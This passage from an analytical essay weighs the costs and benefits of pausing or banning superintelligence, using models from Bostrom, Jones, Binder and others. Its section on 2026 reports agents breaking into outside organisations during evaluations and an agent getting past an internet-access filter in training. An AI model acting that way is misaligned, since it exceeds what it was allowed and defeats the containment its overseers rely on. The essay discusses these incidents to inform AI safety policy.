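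Other assumptions can change the answer just as much. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch immediately. If people also value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay is 29 years. An immediate launch becomes best again if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, but nobody can measure how good that life would be.

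In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that researchers make safety progress fastest once they have the finished system to study. They could then cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year until the system is finished in five years, the best pause is about nine months. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development and pause just before deployment.

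He also finds that a policy of responding to safety tests does better than a fixed launch date. This is a reason for an assembly to vote on whether a system has passed agreed tests, rather than impose a ban for a set number of years.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If we count 100 billion future people as well as the 8.2 billion alive today, delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, even if AI would have prevented every death that year. At today's birth rate, 100 billion more people would be born in less than 800 years, so 100 billion is a modest estimate of how many people could live in the future.

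Waiting also carries some risk of extinction, for example from engineered pandemics. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background risk against the risk of launching. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Still, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

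In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that voters and governments usually care little about people in future millennia, and not much about people now living in other countries. This is true, but defenders of minority vetoes would reply that it doesn't make voters and governments right.

If nobody learns anything during a delay, *d* is zero and a temporary ban loses lives for no gain. The choice is then between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's basic model, launching is better unless the risk is above 97%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would launch only if AI is less likely to cause extinction than the dangers it would remove.

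### How the cost of a ban affects the threshold

The length of a ban changes how many votes a launch should need. Suppose 101 independent delegates, each right 60% of the time, vote on whether a system is safe enough to launch. Suppose also that the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a refusal lasts one year, after which everyone will know which it is. Wrongly launching kills 8.2 billion people, while wrongly refusing allows at most 62 million deaths. Wrongly launching is therefore about 132 times as bad, and the margin rule converts that ratio into the number of votes needed to launch.

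| What a refusal means | Who counts | Votes needed to launch out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year delay | People now alive | 57 |
| A one-year delay | People now alive and 100 billion future people | 60 |
| A permanent ban | People now alive, with Bostrom's lifespans | 47 |

If refusing to launch superintelligence bans it permanently, each person loses 1,360 years of life from a wrong refusal and 40 from a wrong launch, so a minority should be able to order the launch. A supermajority requirement for launching is therefore much easier to defend if a refusal expires and the assembly has to vote again.

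Under the minority-veto argument, people dying of diseases that AI might cure have a strong claim to veto a ban, since they could die because of it, and everyone else has the same claim to veto the launch. If both groups had a veto, the outcome would depend on what happens when they can't agree. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. But Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

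### Growth and longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers AI that makes people much richer but might wipe them out. In the 2023 working paper, Jones first supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and gives humanity a one in three chance of dying out. If the risk is 2% a year, it is best not to use the AI at all.

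If each doubling of income adds only half as much benefit as the one before, and the risk is again 1% a year, people should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. The benefit shrinks so quickly that people who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives to become much richer.

Jones's other model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

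| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger one, because both the benefit and the loss are then measured in lives. The case against blocking AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

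Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk to about 90% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. But he compares adopting AI with never adopting it. Later generations would still get the longer lives after a temporary ban, so his result counts against a permanent ban but not against waiting ten years. It can therefore be consistent with the argument that future people make caution more important. Jones leaves out safety research and acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower.

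*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can learn how dangerous a new technology is. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as people learn more. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. One interpretation is that a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong, so learning about the danger first is more valuable. Firms adopt too quickly if they do not pay for all the harm they cause.

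Gradual adoption suits AI that might cause accidents in one industry at a time. For example, a regulator could allow the AI in warehouses before hospitals and learn from the results. Gradual adoption is less helpful if a single system could destroy humanity wherever somebody first used it.

Later work has not settled the matter. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk. His earlier figures suggest the amount could be large. If people value their lives at about $10 million each, as American estimates imply, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 per person. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and found that a pause was best in some cases after all. These are all theoretical models with invented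 risk figures, more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

### If others carry on

A veto that binds only some developers delays cures less than a worldwide ban would, because the others keep working. It also reduces risk less, and it may let a more careless developer finish first. Suppose the leading developer's system has a 10% chance of causing extinction, which a year's pause would reduce to 8%. Suppose also that a rival, if it caught up during the pause, would launch first with a system that has a 15% chance. If the rival has more than about a 29% chance of catching up, the pause makes extinction more likely.

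Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and that it is unclear who that is. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

Bostrom also sees dangers in a worldwide ban. Governments might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively when the ban ended. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. This needs no enforcement body and ends on its own, but it can last only until a competitor catches up.

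### Who would enforce a long ban

A ban lasting decades would need powerful enforcers. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Governments would also track the researchers able to make AI more capable, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. Bostrom fears that such a system could become totalitarian, or that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the military.

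He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have good personal reasons to wait a little longer. When they retire, their successors will be in the same position.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to prevent this, and international control and narrow legal powers could limit abuse by the enforcers.

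This reply is weaker than it looks, because it depends on developers solving the alignment problem. A few people can use superintelligence to seize power only if it does what they want, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to achieve this. If Scher and colleagues are right, extinction is the main reason for a halt. If developers are in fact on course, a handful of people might take control, but there is less need for a halt that lasts decades.

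### Why supporters of a halt would still wait

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI. It would keep today's systems and allow safe AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. If such tools and ordinary medical research could prevent half the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay would halve. But some medical advances may need the more capable general systems that the agreement would forbid.

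They also argue that governments do not accept a 10% chance of disaster anywhere else, and strictly regulate nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times smaller. Bostrom's surgery example is a fair reply for people who will soon die anyway, but less so for healthy children. A developer would also be imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

Bostrom and Scher and colleagues disagree most sharply about when to pause. Bostrom wants to pause once the system exists, because researchers could then study it directly. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, because once developers have trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control its use, which is harder than preventing the training. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They don't trust early AI systems to do the safety research, since those systems might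 be misaligned or not good enough at the work.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its own models breached outside organisations during tests, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

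The commercial cost of the pause seems to have been small. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put the company's annual revenue well above the figure reported in August, though its sources were unnamed. OpenAI earned this revenue from models it had already trained, so the figure does not measure the pause's effect on later products.

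Existing models stayed in use and other companies kept working during the two-week pause, so it did not cause the roughly 2.4 million deaths that occur worldwide in two weeks. Even if it had postponed every future cure by two weeks, it would have been worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or one in 3,400.

The safety benefits of the pauses are harder to judge, but the August pause did not make OpenAI's containment reliable. That month, the company strengthened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. On 20 September, an agent in a training run still got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable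 models, to last until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Supporters of a halt can point out that a few weeks were not enough, and that the systems escaped while researchers were testing and training them. That is a problem for Bostrom's plan to do most of the safety work on a finished superintelligence. He could answer that the company found these faults only because it had the systems to study. Both points are reasonable, and three months of experience at two companies is too little to show which matters more.

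### Measurements that would help

| What to measure | Result that would favour an early halt | Result that would favour going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How much a few months of safety work reduces failures in the same models | Failures fall steadily but slowly | Failures hardly fall until researchers have a more capable system |
| How often agents escape during tests | Escapes continue after each round of repairs | Escapes become very rare |
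| How many deaths narrower AI could prevent | Most of those that superintelligence could | Very few |
| How soon rivals catch up with a developer that pauses | Several years | A few weeks |

Developers could start by publishing, for each pause they have already made, how many staff moved to safety work, which faults they repaired, and how often agents broke out per million hours of operation before and after the pause. An outside body would need to run the tests, and preferably keep some of them secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. Low failure rates in today's models would still be weak evidence about a superintelligence that could recognise a test.

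To estimate the medical benefits, researchers could compare how quickly new treatments reach patients with and without AI, and record which stage delays them. If clinical trials take most of that time, a more intelligent system may save fewer years than its supporters hope.

People could agree on all these figures and still disagree about a ban, because no measurement can establish how much future generations should count compared with people dying now.
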